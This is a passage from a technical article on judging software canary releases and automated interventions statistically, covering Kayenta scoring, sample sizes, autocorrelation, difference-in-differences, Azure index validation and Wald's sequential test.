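The judge also estimates the size of the difference as the median of all pairwise differences, which is 15 milliseconds in the example. It calculates a 98% confidence interval for the difference and sets a band around zero that extends a quarter of the estimate in each direction. The metric counts as increased only if the whole interval lies above this band. If the interval is roughly symmetrical, the estimate must be at least 3.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.3 for an ordinary 98% interval. This lowers the chance of flagging an unchanged metric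 from 2% to about 0.2%, at least when the readings are independent.

The band shrinks along with the estimated difference, so it is not a margin in the sense of the previous section. With enough data, the judge would flag a slowdown of a tenth of a millisecond. Users who want to tolerate small changes have to set an allowed increase, such as letting the canary's average reach 1.2 times the baseline's.

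Kayenta labels each metric Pass, High, Low or Nodata, depending on whether the canary's readings are similar to the control's, significantly higher, significantly lower or missing. It uses High and Low only for the directions the user cares about. In one of Spinnaker's examples, latency rises 23%, above the allowed 20%, but the metric still passes because the readings vary too much for the increase to be significant. Other tests that look only for a significant difference share this weakness.

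Users sort the metrics into groups, and each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, excluding those labeled Nodata. The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a marginal threshold of 75. A run below 75 ends the canary immediately, and the last run has to reach 95 for the canary to pass. Kaul and Phillips mention that a marginal score can also send the decision to a person.

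An average can hide a serious failure. If 20 metrics are in one group and the only one that fails is the share of failed payments, the score is 95 and the release passes. Users can prevent this by marking a metric as critical, which sets the whole score to zero if that metric gets significantly worse by more than a chosen amount. The score is also zero if at least half of the metrics have no data.

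Google's own service for judging releases is stricter. Davidovič and Beyer report that a single failed check fails the whole evaluation, although the service ignores failures that are normal for that program according to its records. CloudKitchens also began by rolling back a release if any check failed, but unreliable metrics caused many unnecessary rollbacks. It now divides its checks into those that trigger an immediate rollback, those that alert an engineer and those that only record the result. A check moves to a stricter group once it has proved reliable.

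### CloudKitchens' choice of test

CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders, built its own canary system and also chose the Mann-Whitney test. The company compared it with the t-test, which compares averages, and with several measures of the distance between two series. Mann-Whitney produced the fewest false positives on the company's evaluation data. That is a sensible reason to choose it if false rollbacks are the main worry, but a test can also produce few false positives because it rarely detects anything.

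The company later added Fisher's exact test for proportions, such as the share of requests that fail, because it worked much better on small amounts of data. Suppose 6 of the canary's first 200 requests fail and none of the baseline's 200 do. If the versions were equally reliable, all six failures would occur in the canary only about 1.5% of the time. If each version receives 10 requests a second, collecting this evidence takes 20 seconds, when a Mann-Whitney test on one-minute readings would still have no data. However, Fisher's test treats the requests as independent, so its results can be misleading when failures come in bursts.

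In the third quarter of 2025, CloudKitchens' canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases that the company classed as bad, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases rose by only 28%. The new test was one of several improvements made over those months, so we can't attribute the whole increase to it.

### How much traffic the comparison needs

Let p₀ be the failure rate without the change and p₁ the higher rate that the operators want to detect. Each group then needs about

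n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

requests. The 1.645 stands for a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate, and the 1.282 for 90% power. The table shows the results for a normal failure rate of 0.1% and a canary that receives 10 requests a second.

| Failure rate with the change | Requests per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,150 | 2 minutes |
| 0.2% | 25,700 | 43 minutes |
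| 0.11% | 1.8 million | 50 hours |

The times apply only if the operators test once, at the end, because repeated checks with the same test would raise the false alarm rate.

A larger control group shortens the test somewhat. If the control is so large that its failure rate is practically known, the canary needs only about 17,100 requests to detect a doubling, which takes 29 minutes instead of 43. But a control that large usually consists of the long-running production servers, which have warm caches. The time saved may be worth it when comparing a failure rate that hardly depends on the cache, although the fresh baseline is safer for comparing latency.

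A smaller canary takes longer to reveal a doubled failure rate, but about as many requests fail in the meantime. Detection takes 25,700 canary requests, whether they arrive in 43 minutes or in a day, and about 26 of them will fail because of the change. A small canary mainly limits the damage from severe faults, which are obvious almost at once but take a few minutes to undo. In an example from CloudKitchens, a service handles 1,000 orders a minute and sends 5% of its traffic to the canary, so a bad release that takes three minutes to roll back could affect 150 customers.

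When a service had only two servers, adding one canary and one baseline server gave the canary 25% of the traffic, which was too much. CloudKitchens solved this by having its load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, send the canary a chosen percentage instead.

KL and colleagues report that some of Meta's checks skip the smallest canaries, which produce too little data to draw a conclusion. Google recommends running a canary in several stages, starting with a small one that checks for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Larger stages can then add metrics that need more data.

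The tools differ a lot in how long they take. Google's service needs at least five minutes of data. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 readings per metric in each run and suggests starting with three runs of an hour each. Three hours is reasonable for a routine release, but an agent repairing a service during an outage can't wait that long and has to rely on large, obvious effects.

### Readings that repeat one another

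Fifty readings sound like plenty, but successive readings of the same metric tend to be similar. Let ρ be the correlation between one reading and the next, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they move in perfect step. If the correlation fades steadily with time, n readings contain about as much information about the average as

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. For 60 one-minute readings with ρ = 0.8, that is 60 × 0.2 / 1.8, or about 7.

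Taking readings more often doesn't help. A reading every ten seconds would give 360 readings, but the correlation between neighbors would rise to about 0.96, so together they would still provide as much information as about 7 independent readings. To get more information, the operators have to run the canary for longer or spread it over more servers whose metrics vary independently.

A test that treats the 60 readings as independent will underestimate the standard error by a factor of three. Under the same approximation as before, Kayenta's chance of flagging an unchanged metric would be about 30% instead of 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the canary and the baseline drift separately. If they rise and fall together because of shared traffic, the test underestimates the standard error by less and can even overestimate it, since Mann-Whitney doesn't pair readings from the same minute and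 treats the shared movement as noise. Operators can find out which effect is stronger by running A/A tests on their own metrics.

### Why the canary needs its own alarms

Ordinary monitoring usually covers a whole service, where a small canary barely shows. Suppose a canary with 1% of the traffic fails ten times as often as the other servers, 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The overall failure rate is then

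0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.109%

The canary's failures would be easy to miss on a graph of all requests. An alarm set to go off when 0.5% of all requests fail would stay silent until the canary was failing about 40% of its own.

Amazon first deploys new code in a stage it calls "one-box", which Clare Liguori describes in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, an article AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to the US standards agency NIST. The code goes to a single virtual machine or container or, in services without fixed servers, to a small percentage of calls. Because this stage typically handles at most 10% of the requests in a region or in one of its datacenter zones, an alarm for the whole service might miss a problem there. The one-box stage therefore has additional alarms for its own failed requests, latency, processor and memory use, logged errors and health checks. If any of them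 goes off, the deployment system rolls the change back.

These alarms use thresholds, so they work without a control group, but trouble elsewhere can set them off and cause the rollback of a harmless change. Comparing the canary with a control group would avoid many of these false rollbacks but could miss harm that affects both groups, so there is a good case for using both methods.

After the one-box stage, a typical pipeline waits at least an hour before continuing. It can also require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to one function. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 calls is 95% if the new code breaks 3% of calls, but less than 10% if it breaks 0.1%. The minimum ensures that somebody has used the new code, but 100 calls are far too few to reliably detect small increases in failures.

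### When the change also affects the control

A control group shows what would have happened without the change only if the change doesn't affect it. CloudKitchens had outages in which a release changed shared data to a format that the old version couldn't read. The canary servers could read it, so they had a lower error rate than the old servers. An automatic comparison would have rated the release an improvement and deployed it everywhere.

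Shared databases can hide harm in a similar way. If the canary overloads a database that both groups use, its failure rate might rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the control's to 0.8%. The difference is only 0.2 percentage points, although the whole service has become much worse. Google therefore recommends checking metrics against absolute limits as well as comparing the groups. A shared cache can make the canary look better than it is, because the canary may find data there that the control has just loaded.

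A canary can cause damage far beyond its share of the traffic. In one of Meta's replay experiments, a change to the service that ranks recommendations sent wrongly shaped data to a shared prediction service. The affected prediction servers couldn't handle any more requests until somebody restarted them. Nadgowda and colleagues point out that a single such request can disable a server, so the number of servers the canary can reach matters more than the number of requests it sends.

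Meta sends some replayed traffic to separate copies of the services that the tested program calls. For ranking, these copies need less than 1% of the original services' capacity. In 90 days, the copies' servers crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times, often in loops, without directly affecting the servers that handle users' requests. Copying the prediction service would take too many expensive processors, so Meta restricts each experiment to a fixed subset of that service's servers. Both methods could also protect the control group in an ordinary canary.

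Another approach is to check the services the canary depends on. Google can compare back-end servers that receive requests from the canary with those that receive requests from the unchanged version. Meta automatically includes the health checks of a service's most important dependencies. CloudKitchens follows complete operations across several services and checks whether there are fewer of them, fewer succeed or they take longer. This can reveal damage to the old servers, which would make the canary look better in a comparison of error rates.

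Some interventions leave no unaffected group. For example, adding an index to a shared database changes how the database works for every server that uses it.

### Harm that appears only at full scale

Suppose a database can handle 10,000 queries a second and currently receives 8,000. A new release makes 50% more queries per request. With 1% of the traffic on the canary, the total rises to 8,040, and both groups remain fast. If the release received all the traffic, the total would be 12,000 and the database would be overloaded. Running the canary for longer at 1% wouldn't reveal the problem in latency or failures.

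Operators could still detect the problem in the canary by comparing queries per request, which would be 50% higher than in the control group. Multiplying by the full traffic would then show that the database couldn't handle the load. This method works for resources whose use grows in proportion to traffic. It is less reliable for conflicts between simultaneous requests, such as two attempts to change the same record, because these can become much more frequent as more servers run the new code.

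Google advises against judging performance at quiet times, since performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. McKenna (2019), in *Enabling Invisible Infrastructure Upgrades with Automated Canary Analysis*, warns that operating system and programming language upgrades can also cause subtle problems that appear only at scale. Passing a canary at 1% is therefore a reason to expand to 10%, but operators should keep watching for problems at each larger stage.

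### Percentages or regions

A rollout can expand by percentage of traffic, such as 1%, 5% and then 25%, or region by region. Percentages suit a canary comparison better because random assignment can produce comparable groups at every step. Regions differ in customers, hardware and time of day, so a region with the change is a poor match for one without it.

Rolling out by region has an advantage if the checks miss the fault. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* argues that increasing traffic gradually spreads the harm over time. Engineers who later look for the start of the problem will see a slow rise instead of a sudden jump, and may not connect it with the release. With a regional rollout, their graphs almost certainly already show each region separately.

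Whether releasing by percentage or by region does less harm depends on how often the checks catch a bad release. Suppose a bad release that is caught does 1 unit of harm by percentage and 5 by region, because a whole region was exposed. One that is missed does 100 units by percentage and 60 by region, because diagnosis is quicker by region. If the checks catch 95% of bad releases under both methods, the average harm per bad release is about 6 units by percentage and 8 by region. If they catch only 80%, it is about 21 by percentage and 16 by region. With these figures, releasing by percentage is better when the checks catch more than about 91% of bad releases.

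Recording the software version with every request removes much of the disadvantage of percentage rollouts, because engineers can graph the old and new versions separately, even after the rollout. Regional stages don't help much without good checks. CloudKitchens used to wait 60 minutes between its three regions, and many bad releases still reached the third before anybody noticed.

Amazon combines the two methods. Deployment to each group of regions starts with a one-box stage, and then most teams replace at most a third of a region's servers at a time. The first region has little traffic, which limits the damage, and the second has a lot, so customers will probably use all of the new code. Later groups contain more regions, with shorter waits between groups. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region. Deploying to Amazon's 24 regions one at a time would have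 minimized the risk of widespread harm, but it could have taken weeks.

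## Judging an action when there is no control group

An agent that adds an index to a shared database or restarts a service's only copy has no control group, so it has to judge the action against the system's own past. This is harder because agents usually act when a metric is bad rather than at random moments, and a bad metric tends to improve anyway.

Suppose a healthy service has latency readings that follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10. An agent restarts the service whenever a reading exceeds 120. About 2.3% of readings do, and they average 123.7. If successive readings are independent and the restart does nothing, the next reading will still average 100, so measured latency will fall by about 24 milliseconds on average.

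This is regression to the mean. Its average size is

expected fall = (1 − ρ) × (average reading at the time of action − long-run average)

where ρ is again the correlation between one reading and the next. With ρ = 0.5, the next reading falls by about 12 milliseconds instead of 24. The rest of the fall only takes longer. If the correlation fades steadily, latency will average less than 1 millisecond above normal by the fifth reading after the restart.

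An agent that judges its actions only by whether latency is back below 120 will count an action that had no effect as a success 98% of the time if the readings are independent, and 82% of the time if ρ is 0.5.

An agent can get a better baseline by taking a second reading after the one that triggered it. If the readings are independent, this removes the bias completely, because the second reading wasn't chosen for being high. With ρ = 0.5, the second reading averages 112 and the one after it 106, so a useless restart still appears to save 6 milliseconds. Waiting for several readings would reduce the bias further, but the agent may not have that long.

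If latency reaches 160, six standard deviations above normal, chance is no longer a plausible explanation and something is probably broken. But real faults also often clear up without help, so if an agent acts when latency is at its peak, latency will often improve afterward even if the action didn't cause it.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Several methods replace the missing control group with an estimate of how the metric would have moved without the action. They appear here roughly from weakest to strongest, but a strong method whose assumption is false can do worse than a weak one.

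The simplest method is to compare the metric with its value at the same hour last week, which accounts for daily and weekly cycles. Suppose an agent changes a setting on Tuesday at 10:00, and latency at 10:30 is 130 milliseconds, compared with 120 a week earlier. The setting seems to have added 10 milliseconds, but this assumes that nothing else changed during the week, which is rarely true of a busy service. If latency at 9:30 was 128, compared with 118 the week before, the service was already 10 milliseconds slower before the change. If the action was a repair and the service was healthy last week, a match shows that the service has recovered, but not why.

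**Interrupted time series** analysis uses the trend before the intervention. In its basic form, it fits the equation

y = a + bt + cA + dA(t − T)

to the readings y at times t. T is the time of the intervention, and A is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

Say latency climbs by 2 milliseconds a minute, from 100 to 120, and the agent then acts. Ten minutes later, latency has risen to 125, but the old trend would have taken it to 140, so the estimated improvement is 15 milliseconds. That estimate is reasonable if a growing queue was causing the rise. If the cause was the lunchtime peak, when latency always levels off at 125, the action had no effect. Fitting the model to several weeks of data, with a term for the time of day, would help distinguish the two.

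The method also assumes that nothing else happened at time T, since another team's release in the same minute would produce the same jump. Regression to the mean can also exaggerate the improvement. If the agent waits for a high reading before it acts, the last point before the intervention is unusually high, which tilts the fitted line upwards. The standard errors must also account for the correlation between successive readings, for the reasons given in the previous section.

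### Difference-in-differences

Regions are a poor match for a direct comparison, but **difference-in-differences** can be used even if their metrics start at different levels. It assumes that the metrics would have changed by the same amount without the intervention, which is known as the parallel trends assumption.

Suppose an agent restarts a service in one region, where the error rate then falls from 4.0% to 1.5%. In regions where it did nothing, the rate falls from 3.8% to 2.0% over the same period. The estimated effect is

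(4.0 − 1.5) − (3.8 − 2.0) = 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7 percentage points

Most of the improvement would therefore have happened anyway. The estimate is also quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.35 points if each of the four rates comes from 10,000 independent requests. The simple fall of 2.5 points has a narrower interval because it involves only two noisy rates, but it includes the 1.8 points that the agent did not cause.

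Parallel trends can fail when a shared cause changes error rates by the same percentage in every region, rather than by the same number of points. The error rate elsewhere fell by 47%. The same percentage fall would have taken the restarted region from 4.0% to 2.1%, for an estimated effect of 0.6 points instead of 0.7. The difference is small because the regions started at similar levels. If the rate elsewhere had fallen from 1.0% to 0.5%, the estimated effect of the restart would be 2.0 points assuming equal point changes and 0.5 assuming equal percentage changes.

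Choosing comparison regions with similar error rates also reduces the bias from regression to the mean. An agent that always restarts the worst region will tend to pick one whose error rate is high partly by chance, and that region will usually improve more than the others even without a restart. Operators should check that the restart didn't affect the other regions. If it pushed traffic onto them and raised their errors, the restart would look helpful because of the harm it caused.

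Graphs from the hours before the intervention can show whether the regions' metrics were moving in parallel. If they were drifting apart, the estimate is probably wrong. Parallel movement makes the estimate more credible, but it could still be wrong if, for example, a local network fault ended at the moment of the restart.

### Synthetic controls and forecasts

When no single region is a good match, a **synthetic control** may be. This is a weighted average of unaffected regions or services, with the weights chosen so that the average closely followed the metric before the intervention. Suppose 60% of region A plus 40% of region B has tracked a service's latency for weeks. Just before the intervention, A is at 180 milliseconds and B at 230, so the synthetic control is at 200, the same as the service. Afterwards, A rises to 190 and B to 250, which puts the synthetic control at 214, while the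 service is at 205. The service's latency has risen by 5 milliseconds, but it is 9 below the synthetic control, so the estimated effect of the intervention is a 9-millisecond reduction.

The old relationship has to continue, and the intervention must not affect A or B. With 50 candidate regions and only 30 readings, weights can easily match the past perfectly by chance and have no predictive value, so it is sensible to choose them on older data and test them on the days just before the intervention.

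A forecast can also stand in for a control group by predicting the metric from its own history and from other measurements, such as the number of requests. This works only if the action doesn't change those other measurements. If a repair to the payment service from the first section ends the retries, the number of requests drops, and a forecast based on it will predict low latency. The actual latency will match the forecast, so the repair will seem to have made no difference. The hour, the weekday and traffic to an unrelated service are safer inputs. Forecasts are also unreliable in conditions absent from their historical data, which include many serious incidents.

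### Testing the method on times when nobody acted

A placebo test is the equivalent of an A/A test for these methods. It applies the whole method to times when nobody intervened, where it should rarely find a large effect.

The placebo moments have to resemble the moments when the agent acts. In the latency example with independent readings, a fall of 24 milliseconds or more follows only about 5% of randomly chosen readings, so a restart followed by such a fall would look effective. But even without a restart, about half of the falls after readings above 120 are that large.

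The same approach works for difference-in-differences. Operators could repeat the calculation for 200 past hours when all the regions had high error rates and nobody intervened. If 30 of those hours showed an improvement of at least 0.7 points in the region of interest, the p-value would be (30 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 15%. The formula that assumed independent requests gave a significant result, but the placebo p-value is probably more realistic because the past hours contain the bursts and slow drifts that the formula ignores.

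Such hours may be hard to find once an agent responds to every spike. Records from before the agent was introduced can help if the system hasn't changed too much since. It can also help to check a metric that the intervention couldn't have affected. If an unrelated search page also speeds up after the payment service is restarted, something else is probably improving both.

### How Azure SQL Database checks its own indexes

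Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud database service, can create and drop indexes automatically. An index helps the database find rows without reading a whole table, but it takes up space and the database has to update it when the data changes, so it speeds up some queries and slows down others. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) reported that the service had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases.

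Two Microsoft patent applications describe how such a service can check a new index, though the production system may differ because patent applications cover possible designs. In *Automated Validation Of Database Index Creation*, Jovanovic, Jovandic and colleagues (2016) first exclude queries that don't use the table with the new index. For each remaining query, they compare processor time, logical reads and logical writes per execution before and after the change. Logical reads and writes count the data a query handles, whether it is in memory or on disk. These measures vary less than response time, which depends heavily on what else the server is doing.

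The comparison uses Welch's t-test, which allows the two periods to have different amounts of variation and different numbers of executions:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average, s the standard deviation and n the number of executions in each period. Suppose a search query averaged 40 milliseconds of processor time over 900 executions before the index, with a standard deviation of 12. Afterwards it averaged 25 milliseconds over 400 executions, with a standard deviation of 15. Then t is 15/0.85, or about 18, far above the roughly 2.6 needed for significance at the 1% level, the level used in the application.

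The program ignores queries whose processor time did not change significantly. For each of the others, it multiplies the average saving by the number of executions, then adds up the results. It keeps the index if the total saving is above zero. The search query saves 400 × 15 milliseconds, or 6 seconds. If an update that ran 2,000 times now takes 7 milliseconds instead of 5, it uses 4 more seconds. The total saving is then 2 seconds, so the program keeps the index.

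*Database Index Determination and Validation* (Das, Narasayya and colleagues, 2020) compares only queries that ran both before and after the change and whose execution plan changed because of it. The plan is the series of steps the database uses to answer a query. If the change created an index, the new plan must use that index. This excludes many queries that got faster or slower for other reasons. It would also exclude indirect harm, for example if building the index slowed queries that never use it.

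Das and colleagues describe two possible revert rules. One uses the combined result for all affected queries, like the calculation above. The other reverts the index if any query that uses a significant fraction of the database's resources gets significantly worse. The second rule would probably revert the index in the example, because the update used 10 of the 26 seconds of processor time and became 40% slower. This rule protects individual queries but, as they acknowledge, can lose larger improvements elsewhere.

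Comparing the same query before and after the action is much better than watching total processor use, because a change in the number of requests doesn't affect the query's average. But the mix of requests can still change, and a search for a customer with ten orders takes far less work than one for a customer with a million. One of the application's recommendation tools looks for the queries that took the most work over the past few hours. If a query ranked high because the largest customers happened to be using it then, its average could fall later even if the index added for it was useless. A baseline of several days would reduce this risk.

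### How long Azure waits, and what it can miss

According to Microsoft's *Automatic tuning overview*, validation now takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often the affected queries run. Azure reverts the change immediately if it detects a regression, and also reverts it if there is no significant improvement. The second condition is stricter than the usual test for a software release, but it makes sense for an index, which keeps using resources even when it does no noticeable harm.

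Automatic index creation is off by default in Azure SQL Database, but users can apply a recommendation themselves. SQLPerformance's *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) explained that Azure validates a recommendation applied through its web portal, but not one applied by running the same command by hand. The current documentation also says that Azure doesn't validate commands users run themselves.

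Three days is too short for a query that runs once a month. This is a particular problem when dropping an index, because an index that looks unused may support an important report. Das and colleagues therefore suggest looking at 60 days or more of usage before dropping one. Microsoft now requires 90 days without use, unless the index is a duplicate. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* says the service recreates a dropped index if some queries run slower without it. Dropping an index used only by a yearly report could still pass both checks and slow the report the next time it runs.

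Automatic plan correction, a related Azure feature, returns a query to an earlier plan when a new one is slower. theSQLSith (2026) explains in the Microsoft blog post *Query plan regressions got you down?* that the original version looked for a difference of more than three standard deviations in average processor time. If a query averages 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15, a doubling to 40 is an increase of only 20 milliseconds, well below the 45 needed. With 15 executions of each plan and the same variation, Welch's test gives a t of about 3.7 for that increase, which is clearly significant. Azure now uses Welch's test by default.

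Both versions start checking after a certain number of executions have finished, so the fastest executions count first. Fifteen executions might finish in milliseconds while others run for minutes or time out. The check then finds no regression, even though the server may be overloaded. An optional second check five minutes after the plan change includes more of the slow executions. Any agent that measures only completed requests soon after an intervention has the same problem, and counting unfinished requests would help.

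### How often the indexes fail

Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier report in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* that Azure had to revert around 11% of automatically created indexes because they slowed queries down. The share that was actually harmful could be higher or lower, because validation misses some harmful indexes and reverts some harmless ones. If it caught 90% of harmful indexes and wrongly reverted 5% of the rest, an 11% revert rate would mean that about 7% of the indexes were harmful.

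Their own experiments show that the problem goes beyond noise in production metrics. They tuned 724 queries individually, drawn from 14 test and real-world workloads, and ran each query with and without the recommended indexes. Of these, 46 (6.4%) regressed, yet the total running time fell by 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88. One workload accounted for more than four-fifths of that reduction. Three workloads became slower overall, which a revert rule based on the total across all workloads would have missed.

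Most of the serious regressions had a similar cause. Before running a query, the database estimates how many rows each step will produce. If the estimate is far too low, the database may use a new index to search one table again for every row of another, which is very slow when there are millions of rows. Wu and colleagues use this pattern to predict regressions before anybody builds the index. They also suggest telling the database to ignore the index for the one query it harms, which would preserve the benefit for the others.

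### Making a control group from a copy

Engineers can sometimes create the missing control group for a database. Das and colleagues describe cloning a database onto a separate server, adding the indexes only to the clone and sending it a copy of the live traffic. Both databases handle the same queries over the same period. Customers never see the clone, and if it fails, the original continues normally. The two can diverge, however, because the clone may execute operations in a different order.

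*AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2026) reports tests of Meta's indexing system, also called AIM, on thousands of production databases. The system builds candidate indexes on a clone and replays production traffic to see whether they help. This step is necessary partly because MySQL, Meta's database software, may not use a good index. In several production cases, it did not use indexes that would have greatly reduced the resources a query needed. Running AIM continuously saved about 2% of the processor capacity needed for Meta's transaction databases.

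Yadav and colleagues describe the clone test as a guarantee against regressions, but Meta still monitors the average processor time of each type of query afterwards. If an automatically added index makes a query slower, the monitoring system flags the index for removal. Yadav and colleagues call this protection indispensable, since the replayed traffic may not include a monthly report. Meta also splits large databases across many machines but gives every part the same indexes, so an index can slow down a few parts while the tested ones improve.

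Testing on a copy of the database is also slow. *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server* (2026) compared recommendations from a conventional tuning tool and the AI model GPT-5 by building the indexes and running the queries. This testing often took far longer than finding the recommendations, mainly because indexes take so long to build. If an index is easy to drop, it may be better to create it in production and watch the affected queries.

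### Slack's 90% reduction

The 90% fall in customer impact during Slack's deployment safety program comes from a before-and-after comparison for the whole company. The baseline was the peak quarter, February to April 2024, and Slack introduced automatic rollbacks in April.

Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, because the baseline is the worst quarter. If quarterly totals varied around 100 hours with a standard deviation of 30, the worst of eight quarters would average about 143 hours, and a return to normal would look like a 30% improvement. For chance alone to produce a 90% fall, the worst quarter would have to be ten times as bad as a normal one. A few very long incidents could make that possible, but Slack also describes a continuing downward trend, which would be unlikely if one unusually bad quarter explained the whole fall.

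Other details make it harder to say how much the rollbacks contributed. Impact had already improved after the program's first quarter, when the team had only talked to engineers about it. Perhaps the engineers became more careful, or the metric was just fluctuating. The peak came later, once the first projects were delivering changes. Slack believes the peak would have been even higher without new alerts that prompted engineers to roll back by hand, but the total hours can't confirm this. Some of the improvement after April could also have come from work completed before then, because the projects' effects were delayed.

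More direct evidence for the automatic rollbacks comes from the main backend, where many of them kept customer impact below ten minutes, which is how they were supposed to reduce the total. Slack introduced them there first and was still working on them for its frontend, the part users see. If Slack had published the hours separately for the two, readers could have made a rough difference-in-differences comparison, although the frontend was getting better manual rollbacks in the meantime.

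Even a perfect estimate of the reduction in impact would leave out false rollbacks, where the system undid a harmless release, because the metric counts only hours of harm to customers.

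## Testing while the data is still arriving

An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if someone checks the result once, after collecting an amount of data chosen beforehand. Engineers and agents rarely monitor a canary release this way, because waiting an hour for the planned test could leave payments broken for that hour. Instead, they check every few minutes and undo the change as soon as the result is significant.

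Each check is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a change does nothing, and operators run a 5% test at equal intervals, each time on all the data so far. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8% with two checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With a check every minute for an hour, it is about one in three. Successive checks share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly than it would for tests on separate data, but operators who keep checking long enough will almost certainly get a false alarm and undo a harmless change.

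Lindon and colleagues simulated an extreme case, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 observations per group. Both groups had the same distribution, so every alarm was false. The Mann-Whitney test, which Kayenta uses, raised a false alarm in 57 of 100 runs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, did so in 64. This was a practical concern for Netflix because its developers were running Kayenta's tests several times during a canary to catch problems early.

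Repeated checking can also let harmful changes through. If operators test a change for non-inferiority up to twenty times and keep it the first time it passes, a change that worsens the failure rate by exactly the margin has about a 12% chance of passing, compared with 2.5% for a single check.

An agent that revises its own repair after each failed check has a similar problem. If it tries ten useless repairs and tests each one at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a remedy for agents that modify their own prompts, tools or workflows. The agent must collect fresh data for every revised version, and all the versions share one permitted error rate. Lonkar has tested the scheme only in a statistical simulation.

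### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test that compares two specific hypotheses and allows a decision after every observation. Suppose a service normally fails 1% of its requests, and the operators want to undo any change that raises the rate to 2%. They will tolerate a false rollback rate of 1% and a false acceptance rate of 5%.

After each request, the program updates the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 2%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the ratio. A success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

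each failure adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693

each success subtracts ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0102

It takes about 68 successes to cancel one failure.

The limits follow from the permitted error rates. Suppose the program undoes the change when the ratio reaches A. Every series of results that ends there is at least A times as likely with the harm as without it. Adding up all these series, the chance of undoing a harmful change must be at least A times the chance of undoing a harmless one. The operators want those chances to be 95% and 1%, so A is 95. The same reasoning gives the ratio at which the program keeps the change. With α for the false rollback rate and β for the false acceptance rate, the limits on the logarithmic scale are

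upper limit = ln[(1 − β)/α] = ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55

lower limit = ln[β/(1 − α)] = ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99

The running total starts at zero. If it reaches 4.55, the program undoes the change, and if it falls to −2.99, the program keeps it. In between, the program waits for the next request. Seven failures in a row from the start are enough to trigger a rollback, while keeping the change takes 295 successes in a row from the start. If 18 of the first 1,000 requests fail and the total hasn't already reached a limit, it is about 2.5, so the program continues the test.

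The average number of requests the test needs is the average total at the end divided by the average change per request. If the failure rate really is 2%, each request adds an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102, or about 0.0039. The total ends near 4.55 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the rest, for an average of 4.18, so the test takes about 1,070 requests. If the rate is still 1%, the total falls by an average of about 0.0031 per request and ends at −2.91 on average, so the test takes about 930 requests. A test with a single check needs about 2,130 requests for the same error rates.

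Severe faults show up much sooner. If the change makes 10% of requests fail, the same test usually ends after about 80 requests, or eight seconds at 10 requests a second.

The test performs worse when the true failure rate lies between the two hypothesized rates. At about 1.44%, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the test takes around 1,900 requests on average, with some runs taking much longer. At 1.5%, the program keeps about half of the changes. The 5% false acceptance rate applies only to changes that raise the failure rate to 2% or more, so the operators should choose the 2% figure as carefully as they would a margin.

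Testing for too high a failure rate can be worse than not testing. Suppose the operators expect only serious faults and set up the test to compare 1% with 10%. Each success now subtracts 0.095 from the total, because a success is less likely at a 10% failure rate than at 1%. If the change actually doubles the rate to 2%, the total falls on average, and the program will usually keep the change.

### When nobody knows how large the harm might be

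An agent can rarely predict whether a bad change will double the failure rate or multiply it by ten. A mixture test checks for many possible sizes of harm at once, and a comparison with gambling shows why this doesn't raise the false rollback rate.

If the change is harmless, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A failure, which happens 1% of the time, doubles the ratio, and a success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. The average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99), which is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. So if the program undoes the change only when the ratio reaches 100, its false rollback rate is at most 1%, no matter how often it checks the ratio.

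The gambler can also put half a dollar on a failure rate of 2% and half on 10%. The combined game is still fair, so the limit of 100 still works. If the true rate is 2%, the half-dollar on 2% has to grow 200-fold instead of 100-fold, which takes about 180 more requests on average. That delay is modest, and the test now also catches a 10% failure rate quickly. In practice, mixture tests usually spread the money over a continuous range of possible effects.

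*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* applies this to a canary and a control group by looking only at failures. If the groups receive equal traffic and the change is harmless, the next failure is equally likely to come from either. With all possible splits weighted equally in advance, the ratio after n failures, k of them in the canary, is

ratio = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

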